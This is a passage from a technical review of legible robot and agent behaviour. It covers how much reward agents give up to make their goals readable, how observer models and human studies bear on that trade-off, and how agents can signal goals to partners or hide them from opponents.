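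The study compared one legible policy with one optimal policy, so it cannot show which β works best. It also does not report how much reward the legible policy gave up. In a maze with several equally short paths, some of the gain in accuracy may have required no loss of reward.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) tested a legible planner for service robots by showing people three successively longer parts of a movement. People guessed the goal more accurately than with a conventional planner after the first and second parts, but not after the third. This pattern is expected if legible motion mainly helps people guess the goal sooner. The movements still fell short of the study's standard for high legibility, so a robot can be significantly more legible than an efficient one and still be hard to read.

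### When the designer misjudges the observer

The designer has to guess β, the observer's list of possible goals, and what the observer can see. If any of these guesses is wrong, the agent can give up reward without becoming more legible.

A designer who overestimates β assumes that people expect a more efficient agent than they do, and therefore that they will notice a small deviation. In the table above, a designer who believes that β is 2 would choose the middle route and expect the observer to give A a probability of 0.92. If β is really 0.5, the observer gives A only 0.72. The opposite error does more harm in this example. A designer who believes that β is 0.5 would choose the wide route and expect a probability of 0.85, but an observer with β = 2 would find that route so odd that they would give A only 0.20. People who expect more efficiency learn more from a small detour, but it also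 takes a smaller deviation to make them stop trusting the agent.

β can also vary from moment to moment. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use a temperature λ, which plays the part of 1/β, to represent inattention. A pedestrian who is texting has a large λ and learns little from the robot's movements. In one of their two experiments, with 45 participants, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

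The other experiment, also with 45 people, showed what happens when a robot signals the wrong thing. Each participant walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. One controller signalled the robot's destination, which was hardly in doubt because the robot always headed for the opposite end. People needed to know on which side it would pass them. Two other controllers signalled a passing side and adapted it to the person's movement. Participants rated these two 5.75 and 5.66 for competence on a 9-point scale. They gave 4.62 to the controller that signalled its destination and 5.05 to one that signalled nothing, but the difference between those two scores was not significant. People also changed speed more abruptly when the robot signalled its destination than when it signalled a passing side. Yet the controllers did not differ significantly in how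 quickly and accurately people felt they could tell where the robot was going, so a designer who asked only about that would have missed the problem.

Even when a robot chooses the right goals to distinguish, its movement can be hard to read from where the observer is standing. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) projects the robot's path and the goals onto the flat picture that the observer sees, and calculates legibility there. A swing to the right is obvious from above but barely visible from the side. If the observer's angle shrinks all sideways distances to a fifth of their true length, the sideways movement and the gap between the goals both shrink by that factor, so the evidence in the log-odds formula falls to a twenty-fifth. In one of the paper's examples, the robot swings upwards instead, because the further bottle appears higher in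 the observer's picture.

People watched videos of a simulated robot arm, seen from the side or at an angle, and guessed its goal. They were right 20% of the time when the movement was planned for an observer who could see everything, and 44% of the time when it was planned for their actual viewpoint. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, random guessing would give 50%, so the first movement would have misled them and the second, though much better, would still not have been legible. In the paper's illustrations, the movements for different viewpoints all have the same cost, so a robot can make a full detour and gain no legibility if it swings in a direction the observer can't see.

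People may also disagree with the designer about which movements are efficient. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that different people expect a complex robot to move in different ways. She suggests learning these expectations from each observer's demonstrations, or familiarising people with how the robot moves. Persiani and Hellström point out a similar weakness in the legible MDP, which uses the same MDP for the agent and the observer. For example, if a robot knows that a door is locked and the observer doesn't, the robot's most efficient path may look to the observer like a deliberate detour to another goal.

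*A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared several legibility formulas with people's judgements of movements that none of the formulas had generated. This makes the comparison fairer than testing each formula on movements designed to score well on it. Most formulas agreed moderately well with people's judgements, but none captured everything that affected them. Only one formula included the viewing angle, although the angle affected how people judged the movements.

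### How much do people exaggerate?

One way to decide how far a robot should deviate is to copy what people do. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it to someone else. In one experiment the demonstrators changed their behaviour to signal their goals, and in another they taught an observer which features of a task earned rewards. Their behaviour closely matched the predictions of a model in which demonstrators choose actions based on what an observer will learn from them. Programs that infer rewards from behaviour also learned more from the demonstrators.

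People do deviate to communicate, but they may not do it by taking a wider path. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) object that it is unclear how much a robot should exaggerate, and whether people exaggerate to express intent at all. They filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter ignored the participants. In the other, the experimenter watched, and participants tried to make their target clear through movement alone.

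Most participants showed no noticeable exaggeration, defined as a deviation of roughly 15 centimetres. The exceptions came mainly when one bottle partly blocked the other. An earlier experiment by Sartori and colleagues, using more precise measurements, found deviations of at most 1.6 centimetres. Instead, people moved more slowly, taking an average of 750 milliseconds rather than 650. They also opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, 59% of the way through rather than 71%, and some changed how they grasped the bottle. In a pilot, two people who already knew about the research did exaggerate the way Dragan and Srinivasa's robot does, which suggests that this style may be partly learned.

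Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated arm every combination of these four cues and showed the videos to 30 people. The score was the fraction of the video a person watched before guessing correctly, or 1 if the guess was wrong, so lower scores are better.

| Cues in the arm's movement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path only | 0.629 |
| Slower movement and changed grasp | 0.460 |
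| Slower movement, changed grasp and exaggerated path | 0.471 |
| Slower movement, changed grasp and earlier hand opening | 0.458 |
| All four cues | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made people's guesses significantly worse. The best result included exaggeration, but adding it to the other three cues improved the score by only 0.014, and adding it to the slower movement and changed grasp made the score slightly worse. Adding it to a changed grasp alone lowered (improved) the score from 0.515 to 0.493, though the researchers did not test that difference separately.

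This result seems to contradict the experiment with the moving dot, where a wider path clearly helped. The viewing conditions may explain the difference. Dragan and Srinivasa's dot moved across a flat scene, so viewers could see its full deviation. Kebüde and colleagues' viewers watched a three-dimensional arm on a screen from a single angle and had trouble judging depth, and the arm always exaggerated its motion horizontally. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that exaggeration needs to account for the viewpoint and the position of the objects.

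The human demonstrations also suggest that a legible agent could give up reward in ways other than taking a wider path. A path formula can only make the robot swing wider, but slowing down or changing its grip may convey the same goal while sacrificing less reward. The slower reaches took 15% longer, which is a drawback if time matters, but slowing down adds nothing to the distance travelled.

Newer systems make it easier to adjust the amount of deviation, but their designers have not always tested the settings on people. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a program to generate movements at any requested level from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible. In simulated reaching tasks, measured legibility rose smoothly as they raised the level. The levels are ranks among the movements in the training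 data, so a level of 0.5 means that a movement scored higher than three quarters of the others, not that the robot travels a certain distance further or that a certain share of people would guess its goal. Shi and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Such a test could show people movements from several levels, stop each one halfway, and ask which goal the robot is heading for, with "neither" as a possible answer. This would show whether the program's most legible movements are also the ones people understand best.

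## Can legible behaviour pay for itself?

The reward loss calculated so far counts only the agent's own reward and leaves out the effect of whatever the observer does with the information. A partner who acts on an early, correct guess may gain more reward than the agent gives up. In that case, the two together earn more than they would if the agent followed the optimal policy for its own task.

People who work together seem to behave this way. *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, a formal theory of signalling through movement, assumes that two people lifting a table try to make the whole lift succeed, not just their own half. *Joint Action* describes experiments in which leaders who knew the target of a movement exaggerated its height so that followers who didn't know the target could recognise it. People may also signal more when they lack an easier way to communicate. In *Informing, Coordinating,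 and Performing*, pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when experimenters restricted what they could hear.

### The break-even condition

Write G for the partner's gain, which is the expected reward it earns when the agent follows a legible policy π, minus what it earns when the agent follows the optimal policy. The legible policy is better for the pair when

G > V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

The right-hand side is the agent's reward loss, as before. The left-hand side depends on how much a wrong or late guess harms the partner.

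Suppose a partner has to join the agent at A in the three-route example. The partner sets off as soon as it sees which route the agent takes, and it heads for A with the probability it assigns to A, which is 0.43 for the direct route, 0.85 for the middle one and 0.98 for the wide one. If it heads for B by mistake, it loses W units of reward. The pair's expected loss is the agent's own loss plus W times the probability of a mistake.

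| Cost of a mistake, W | Pair's loss, direct route | Pair's loss, middle route | Pair's loss, wide route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The middle route does as well as the direct one at W = 2.4, where the fall of 0.42 in the probability of a mistake makes up for the 1 unit that the agent gives up. The wide route becomes better than the middle one at a W of about 15. W plays the same role as the weight α, except that it multiplies the probability of the true goal instead of its logarithm. The designer doesn't have to guess what legibility is worth, because the loss from the partner's mistakes is measured in the same units as the loss from the detour.

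The gain also depends on how the partner makes decisions. If it always heads for the likelier goal, the middle route is enough to send it to A. The wide route then wastes 2 units, however large W is, because the extra certainty doesn't change what the partner does.

Sometimes the agent's detour doesn't delay the pair, because two agents that have to meet finish only when the later one arrives. Suppose the agent could reach A at step 5 but would then wait until step 12 for a partner that had gone to B first. A detour that brings the agent to A at step 7 and the partner at step 8 saves the pair four steps.

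*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the condition with a leader and a follower who have to meet at an exit that only the leader knows. If the leader takes its shortest route, the follower can't tell exits B and C apart for the first five steps and has to trail behind, and the two make 18 moves in total. A longer but clearer route for the leader reduces the total to 16, because the follower saves two more moves than the leader adds.

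### Two agents that have to meet

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested whether this works over a whole task. Each team had a leader, which knew the order in which to tackle the targets, and a follower, which had to infer the next target from the leader's actions. The follower always used an optimal policy for the target it inferred. The leader used either an optimal policy or a PoLMDP policy, which it learned by practising with a partner that behaved optimally.

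In the foraging task, two agents collected six food items from a grid. Neither agent could pick up an item alone, so a follower that went to the wrong item delayed the team. Faria and colleagues used seven grid sizes and ran 250 simulations per grid with each kind of leader, giving both teams the same layouts and order of items. They dropped seven layouts because of a software error.

Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps in five of the seven grids. The other two grids showed little difference, with 38 steps versus 39 in the 5×5 grid and 54 versus 55 in the 8×8 grid. Followers of a legible leader also identified each next item half a step to one step sooner in grids up to 8×8, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner in the larger ones.

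We can use the reported test statistics to compare these two benefits. The table shows how often the team with the legible leader did better when we pair every run of one team with every run of the other, counting ties as half. A value of 50% would mean no advantage.

| Grid | Team finished sooner | Follower identified items sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | no significant difference | 57% |
| 6×6 | 58% | 61% |
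| 7×7 | 60% | 62% |
| 8×8 | no significant difference | 72% |
| 10×10 | 59% | 76% |
| 15×15 | 59% | 79% |
| 20×20 | 57% | 75% |

Faria and colleagues conclude that both advantages tend to widen as the grid grows, but by this measure only the second one does. The follower's much earlier knowledge in large grids led to a modest advantage in finishing time. This may be partly because a leader with more room takes longer detours. Differences between layouts also add noise to the percentages, which a layout-by-layout comparison would have removed. The leader may have gained some of its clarity without taking a longer path, since large open grids offer many equally short paths.

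Faria and colleagues call the follower's advantage significant at every grid size, although they report p = 0.08 for the 5×5 grid. That value is probably a misprint, because their test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.008. Similarly, they report 0.03 for finishing times in the 6×6 grid, where the test statistic implies about 0.003. Their conclusion that the advantage is significant at every size therefore seems right.

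The second task was a pursuit in which two hunters had to catch seven prey that always moved as far from them as they could. Each condition had 200 runs in each of three grids. In the 10×10 grid, teams with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for teams with an optimal leader. In the larger grids, the type of leader made no significant difference. Both teams took about 135 steps in the 15×15 grid and 315 in the 20×20 grid.

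In the 15×15 grid, followers of a legible leader still identified the next prey significantly sooner, but the team finished no earlier, so the follower's gain presumably only offset the leader's loss. In the 20×20 grid, followers needed about 41 steps to identify the prey whichever leader they had, so the signalling had no benefit to offset that loss. Legibility has a further disadvantage when the prey can exploit it, which the food items could not do.

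In both tasks, the follower was a program that inferred goals with a Bayesian model, much as the legible reward assumes. This favoured legibility, since a human follower might have missed some of the signals.

### When teammates signal too much

A PoLMDP leader maximises legibility alone, so it never compares its own loss with the follower's gain. The learning method in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to making this comparison. After each action, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a weight times the amount by which the action has moved its partner's belief towards the true goal. (This weight is written β in the paper, but it has the same role as α.) The bonus falls to zero once the partner is certain, so the agent can't keep collecting it by waiting beside its goal.

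The main test used a maze of 10 by 16 squares with four exits. Again, only the leader knew the right exit, and both agents had to arrive together. Each agent received 1 for success and lost 0.1 for every move. With α = 0.01, the pair averaged 0.89, while the best of five established learning methods averaged 0.54.

Raising α to 0.1 made the leader even clearer but lowered the score substantially. Without any bonus, the follower correctly identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the episode to do so. As α increased, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% and the time it needed almost halved. Legibility was therefore still improving at a weight that lowered the pair's score, so anyone who tuned α by measuring legibility would have chosen too large a value.

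Legibility doesn't account for the whole gap between 0.89 and 0.54, because the five rival methods had no step for inferring the partner's goal. A fairer comparison keeps that step and sets α to 0. With SARSA, another learning rule, adding the legibility bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20%, and with a Deep Q-Network the increase was 10%. Both versions still averaged below zero in score, far behind the best of the five rivals, so the choice of learning rule mattered more than legibility did.

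A second task had three agents and six landmarks. The first agent knew the target, the second could watch only the first, and the third could watch only the second. The best version with a legibility bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best method without one. The Deep Q-Network version with the bonus scored only −1.88.

### People working beside a robot arm

A human partner may respond less neatly than a program. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible, and "functional", which avoided collisions but could twist and turn. The researchers deliberately chose the least legible of a small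 set of paths for the functional motion, which made it a weak baseline, so the most informative comparison is between predictable and legible motion.

In the test order, where the cups stood close together, people took 33% less time to identify the cup when the motion was legible than when it was predictable. In an easier order, where the cups were far apart, the two motions worked equally well because the predictable one was already clear enough.

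The saving in total time was smaller. Dragan and colleagues found no significant difference between legible and predictable motion in how long people took to put the last ingredient on the tray (p = 0.27). Some people identified the cup early but then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check that they were right. This used up part of the time they had gained.

The legible motion probably still saved a little time, since 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with it. If each person had been equally likely to finish sooner with either motion, 15 or more would have done so with the legible one about 4 times in 1,000. The reported test seems to have failed to detect the saving because it treated the 54 trials as coming from 54 different people, which would explain its degrees of freedom of 2 and 51.

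Even so, the study measures only the benefit side of the break-even condition, because the researchers gave all the motions the same duration. The robot covered a longer path in the same time, so its detour never delayed the order. A robot already moving at its top speed would arrive later. That delay would matter because the robot took longer than the participants to finish its part. When the agent is the slower partner, its detour delays the pair by the full amount, and the person spends the saved time waiting.

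People may value clarity even if it saves them little time. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion, and participants tended to rate it as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable. When Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 other people, who did not have to infer a goal, about 70% said the predictable motion was closer to what they expected. The participants in the main study had apparently come to see the motion that helped them as natural.

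### Legible examples for a learner

A teacher can make up for the reward it loses on a detour over time, because it loses reward only during the lesson, while the learner can use what it has learned many times. In their earlier PoLMDP paper, Faria and colleagues tested legible teaching on a learner program that used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. They used four 10×10 mazes with six possible goals each. After every example, the learner guessed which goal the teacher was pursuing.

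In one test, each example paired a random position in the maze with the action the teacher would take there. The learner was correct about 80% of the time after 5 examples from a PoLMDP policy, but needed 7 examples from an optimal policy to do as well. From 12 examples on, it did about equally well with either policy. In the other test, the learner saw the steps of a complete trajectory in order, and there was no significant difference between the policies. Successive steps already lead the learner towards the goal, so a clearer choice of path adds less.

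Needing two fewer examples is useful if each one takes an expert's time. But the benefit depends on the learner inferring the goal and then planning for itself. A learner that simply copied the teacher's actions would also copy the detours and keep losing reward after the lesson.

### Signalling to someone who suspects the agent

Telling a partner the goal in words often takes less effort than showing it with a detour, but words may not help if the partner doubts the agent's intentions. Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026), in *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, point out that a robot's claim to mean no harm is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks it is trying to harm them. In the scenario they consider, a person watches a robot near something valuable and can stop it at any time, and the robot has to show what it is *not* trying to do.

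The method starts with a list of forbidden actions, such as a cleaning robot opening a safe. It then calculates Q-values for an imaginary agent rewarded only for taking those actions. In each state, the legible avoidance strategy chooses an action with the lowest possible Q-value for this agent, while keeping the expected task reward at or above a threshold ℓ. The threshold acts as a limit of δ = V*(s₀) − ℓ on the reward lost over the whole task. Under a second strategy, preemptive commitment, the robot first goes as quickly as it can to a state from which it can no longer take any forbidden action, for example by closing the door to the room with the safe, and then turns to its task.

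Rani and colleagues showed simulated robots to 30 people, who played caretakers protecting a valuable item. Each person saw both strategies and an optimal policy in three settings.

| Measure | Optimal policy | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected intent to damage the item (1–7) | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Predictability (1–7) | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Overall trust (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
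| Participants who stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

Legible avoidance made people significantly less suspicious than either alternative, and they rated the robot as significantly more predictable. The differences in overall trust were not significant. (On whether people felt able to predict the robot's next action, the paper's text reports a significant advantage over the optimal policy, but its table gives p = 1.000 for that comparison.)

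In this setting, the robot's reward for signalling is being allowed to continue. If stopping the robot loses the task's whole value, a fall in the stopping rate from 13% to 7% would justify giving up about 7% of that value. The evidence for such a fall is thin, because only four people stopped the robot in one case and two in the other. Participants also judged simple grid worlds in which nothing real was at stake, and Rani and colleagues expect that people might be more cautious where a violation could be catastrophic.

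The result for preemptive commitment is surprising because closing the door is, in theory, the more convincing signal. A signal is credible if an agent with bad intentions would lose too much by sending it. A thief who closes the door loses the chance to steal, whereas one who moves away from the safe can come back later. But the robot had to approach the valuable item to make its commitment, and Rani and colleagues suspect that this is why eight people stopped it. An agent that gives up reward to send a signal can lose even more if the observer misreads it, because the interruption adds to the loss from the detour.

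### When the trade-off disappears

If the designer can write down the joint reward and has an accurate model of the partner, there is no trade-off to tune. The optimal policy for the joint reward already includes any signalling that raises that reward overall. With W = 10 in the three-route example, that policy takes the middle route without any β, δ or α. The trade-off returns if the designer wants more clarity than the partner can use, since the wide route would reduce the pair's reward by another 0.7.

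At W = 10, the middle route saves an attentive partner 4.2 units on average and an inattentive one nothing. The agent gives up 1 unit either way, so the route yields a net gain only if the partner watches at least 24% of the time. An agent that can't tell whether its partner is watching may take a net loss on many of its signals.

The trade-off also remains when legible behaviour benefits someone whose reward the agent doesn't count. A delivery robot that swings aside early may save pedestrians more time than it loses, but they don't compensate its operator for the slower delivery. Unless the designer includes the pedestrians' time in the robot's reward, the detour counts only as a loss, and the operator still has to decide how large a loss to accept.

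## What changes when observers see only part of the behaviour, or some are opponents?

The methods described so far assume that the observer sees every step and wants the agent to succeed. Real observers sometimes look away or have their view blocked, and some would use an early guess about the agent's goal to obstruct the agent, as the fleeing prey may have done in the pursuit experiment. A detour wastes reward if nobody sees it, and it can lose the agent even more if an opponent sees it and interferes.

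### Rewards that depend on an observer's belief

An L-MDP includes the observer's belief in the state and penalises the agent while the observer is unsure of its goal. In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein generalised this to the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), in which the reward can depend on the belief in any way the designer chooses. The belief can be about the agent's abilities or awareness instead of its goal. In one example, an observer doubts that a robot can handle an oddly shaped block, so the robot picks the block up and puts it down again to show that it can. In another, a car brakes immediately to show that it has noticed a pedestrian. The designer can also include the possibility that the agent is acting at random and penalise the agent when the observer believes this. In a maze, this penalty led the agent to take a smaller detour.

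OAMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary MDPs, which take polynomial time. Miura and Zilberstein prove that, with a Bayesian observer and a fixed number of steps, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. A polynomial-time method would also lead to one for every other problem that needs only polynomial memory. The problem is this hard because the observer's belief can record everything the agent has done. In the proof, each action sets a variable in a logical formula to true or false, the belief stores these choices, and the agent earns a reward only if they make the formula true. Even if every outcome is certain and the agent's action may depend only on its current state, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no polynomial-time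 method for that either.

These results concern the worst case. In Miura and Zilberstein's tests, an exact search could not solve some maze and car problems within an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. A method that samples simulated runs improved on the optimal task policy in every problem except one, where that policy was already best. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) simplifies the problem by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a regular grid.

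### Observers who see only some squares

An OAMDP assumes that the observer sees every state and action. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* drops this assumption. After each action a, the observer receives an observation o, which might be the agent's position or nothing at all. The observer therefore has to infer where the agent is as well as where it is going. If each state s includes both the agent's position and its goal, the new belief is

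b′(s′) ∝ Σ P(o|a,s′) P(s′|s,a) P(a|s) b(s), summed over the previous states s and actions a.

P(a|s) is the usual softmax rule. The observer predicts where the agent might have gone, then gives more weight to the positions that fit the observation. The agent can do the same calculation because the model assumes that the agent knows what the observer saw. That assumption is reasonable if certain squares are always visible, but less so if the observer sometimes looks away.

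Not seeing the agent is also evidence about its goal. In one small maze, an agent heading for the middle goal would probably have crossed one visible square. An agent with another goal stayed out of that square, which lowered the probability the observer assigned to the middle goal.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give an example in which a robot wastes its detour because the observer sees only part of the scene. They apply Dragan and Srinivasa's time-weighted legibility score to the visible part of the movement. A straight path scored 0.440. A path exaggerated for an observer who could see everything scored only 0.333, because it missed the visible area. A path planned for the observer's actual view scored 0.452, barely better than the straight path.

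Tests of the partial-observation model used mazes where each move had a reward of −0.01, with γ = 0.99. The first maze had three possible goals, and the observer could see only one row. In the second, the agent could take a short route or a longer one with more visible squares, and the observer noticed it in a visible square only half the time. The table compares the optimal task policy with the observer-aware policy. The legibility rewards are the reported totals minus the task reward.

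| Maze and goal | Task reward, optimal policy | Task reward, observer-aware policy | Legibility reward, optimal policy | Legibility reward, observer-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First maze, left goal | −0.13 | −0.15 | −3.99 | −3.44 |
| First maze, middle goal | −0.11 | −0.18 | −3.45 | −2.92 |
| Second maze, left goal | −0.08 | −0.10 | −3.18 | −2.92 |

These task rewards correspond to about 16 moves instead of 14 for the left goal in the first maze, 20 instead of 12 for the middle goal, and 10 instead of 8 in the second maze. In the second maze, the agent took the short route when the observer always noticed it in visible squares, and the longer route when the observer noticed it there only half the time. At that rate, crossing three visible squares instead of one lowers the agent's chance of going unseen from 50% to 12.5%.

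Some of the agent's extra moves in the first maze were the repeated visits to a visible square described earlier. These visits are worthwhile only if a long hidden path lies ahead. Suppose the observer's doubt gives the agent a penalty of u per step, and a return visit takes two steps and halves the doubt. With n hidden steps to go, the visit avoids a penalty of nu/2 and adds at most 2u, so it is worthwhile if n is greater than 4, ignoring the small penalty for moving. In a smaller maze with a short path to the goal, the agent went straight there.

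### Why a legible agent also needs a task reward

The researchers found that a reward based only on the observer's belief can leave the agent with too little reason to finish. They prove that, without discounting, the best policy reaches the goal if every unfinished step carries at least some fixed penalty. The penalty for the observer's doubt doesn't meet this condition, because it can shrink towards zero. If it starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, it adds up to only 0.2 even if the agent never finishes.

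In the first maze, the penalty became so small after the agent had shown itself on the left that the solver had trouble finding a policy that reached the goal. The problem was clearer when the agent was rewarded for making its next action predictable. The agent stayed hidden and chose "down" forever, and the observer correctly predicted each action despite being wrong about where the agent was.

Their remedy is to add the task reward, multiplied by a small positive number λ:

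new reward = belief reward + λ × task reward.

Dividing the right-hand side by λ gives the task reward plus 1/λ times the belief reward, and doesn't change which policy is best. This is the weighted sum from earlier, with α = 1/λ. A λ chosen only to make sure the agent arrives therefore also determines how much reward it gives up for legibility, and the smaller λ is, the more it gives up.

Legibility dominated in the experiments, even though the λ of 1 sounds like an even balance. The penalty for each move was 0.01, while the penalty when an observer thought the three goals equally likely was more than 0.8 per step. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because with γ = 0.99 an agent that walks endlessly and avoids the walls loses at most 1 in total. The agents did reach their goals once the task reward was added.

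### Rewarding an agent for revealing or hiding its goal

An agent facing an opponent may benefit from being hard to read. In an OAMDP, a designer can reward the agent when the observer believes it has a false goal or remains uncertain. Miura and Zilberstein note that an agent can stay obscure by doing nothing, so the designer has to include the task reward here too.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, use one formula for both purposes. They train an agent to maximise

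E[reward] + α I(A;G|S).

(They write β for the weight, but it has the same role as α.) I(A;G|S) is the mutual information between the action and the goal, given the state. To calculate it, write π_g(a|s) for the agent's policy when its goal is g, and π₀(a|s) for the average of these policies over the possible goals. The information is the average of

ln[π_g(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

over the goals, states and actions that come up. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the observer's probability for the true goal after seeing the action, divided by its prior probability. With two equally likely goals, the average is 0 if the agent acts the same way for both and ln 2, or 0.69, if every action reveals the goal.

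This is nearly the same logarithmic score that Persiani and Hellström use for legibility, except that the observer here knows the agent's actual policies instead of assuming a softmax rule. The designer therefore doesn't need a separate model of the observer, but a real observer may not be able to use all the available information.

A positive α rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative α rewards it for hiding that goal. At α = 0 only the task reward matters, so the agent may reveal or hide its goal by accident. If training finds the best policy for each α, moving α away from zero in either direction cannot raise the task reward.

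In the main experiment by Strouse and colleagues, an agent called Alice knew which of the two top corners of a 5×5 grid held the reward, and another agent, Bob, had to work it out by watching her. They trained Alice alone, then trained Bob with her policy fixed. Alice's first move revealed the goal when α = 0.025, while at α = −0.025 she went straight up and turned only when she had to. Both policies used shortest paths, so neither gave up any reward. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. At α = 0, Alice mixed the two strategies at random, and Bob's results fell between the other two cases, closer to the one where she shared the goal.

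In a second game, Alice could take a direct path to a key that opened only the correct door, or hide her goal by taking a longer path to a master key that opened both. Bob started closer to the doors, so he could beat her if he learned the goal early. With α = 0 or 0.25, Alice always took the direct path, and Bob beat or tied her almost every time. With α = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time. The same α led to different strategies depending on how training began, so a designer has to check what the agent learned.

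### When a friend and an opponent are both watching

A single positive weight can't suit every situation if some observers are opponents. Suppose an agent is going to A, and observers initially think A and B equally likely. The agent can feint towards B, take a neutral route or exaggerate towards A, which leads observers to give A a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively. The feint and the exaggeration each lose 1 unit of reward.

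A partner or an opponent goes to A with the probability it assigns to A. The agent loses 10 units if a partner doesn't come and 8 units if an opponent does. The table shows the agent's expected total loss.

| Who is watching | Feint | Neutral route | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner only | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Opponent only | 2.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

When the partner and the opponent are both watching, the correct weight on the probability of A is 10 − 8 = 2. Exaggerating raises that probability by 0.3, which is worth 0.6, less than the 1 unit the agent gives up by exaggerating. The weight should be 10 when only the partner is watching and −8 when only the opponent is. If the agent faces each situation once and always makes the best choice, it loses 14.6 in total. With a fixed weight of 10, it exaggerates every time and loses 19.8, which is worse than the 18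 it would lose by ignoring legibility and always taking the neutral route.

The conflict eases if the friend and the opponent perceive different things. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a truck that delivers two of four packages, which are split evenly between two factories. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, but an opponent can't. If the truck loads both packages at the same factory, the friend knows exactly which two it has, while the opponent can't rule out any of the six possible pairs.

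Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by taking the number of goals the opponent still considers possible, subtracting the number the friend still considers possible, and dividing by the total number of goals minus one. The truck's plan gets (6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 1, the highest possible score. If the truck took one package from each factory, the friend would have four possible pairs left, and the score would be 0.4. A designer can also set separate limits, such as at least five possible goals for the opponent and at most two for the friend. The score doesn't include the plan's cost, but the paper's optimal method considers only plans that fit within a fixed number of steps.

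Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a weight, from −1 for a committed opponent to 1 for a close ally. The robot maximises a sum over all observers. Each ally adds its weight times the legibility of what it sees, and each opponent adds the absolute value of its weight times one minus the legibility of what it sees. Legibility is 0 for an opponent who never sees the robot, so the robot can hide by staying out of the opponent's view. It can instead head for a decoy goal while the opponent is watching.

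| Observers' views | Strategy | Friend, straight path | Friend, planned path | Opponent, straight path | Opponent, planned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly overlapping (weights 1 and −1) | Avoidance | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0.438 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping (weights 1 and −1) | Decoy | 0.438 | 0.539 | 0.438 | 0.294 |
| Friend's view inside opponent's (1 and −0.25) | Decoy | 0.431 | 0.390 | 0.442 | 0.400 |
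| Opponent's view inside friend's (0.25 and −1) | Decoy | 0.442 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.368 |

When the robot could pass through the friend's view without entering the opponent's, its goal became clearer to the friend and the opponent couldn't see it move. When one view lay inside the other, misleading the opponent misled the friend about as much. In the third row, the planned path scored worse than the straight one on the stated objective, at 0.54 compared with 0.57. This may be because the program optimises a slightly different function, which rewards belief in the decoy instead of disbelief in the true goal. All these scores come from the observer model, as no people took part.

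The objective has no term for the length or cost of the path. Efficiency matters only because the modelled observer expects efficient movement and the program starts from a straight line. Yammanuru and colleagues found that the paths became more extreme the longer the program ran, and they stopped it after 1,000 rounds. The number of rounds therefore limited the detour, but a designer couldn't use it to set a limit on lost reward in advance.

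### Opponents who expect a feint

A feint works only if the opponent doesn't expect one. Miura and Zilberstein point out that if an agent goes towards Y to hide that its goal is X, an observer who knows the trick may infer X. Suppose that in the example above, agents going to A always feint towards B, and agents going to B always feint towards A. An opponent who learns this will be certain of A after seeing a feint towards B. If only that opponent is watching, the feint costs the agent 9 units instead of 2.6, while the neutral route still costs 4.

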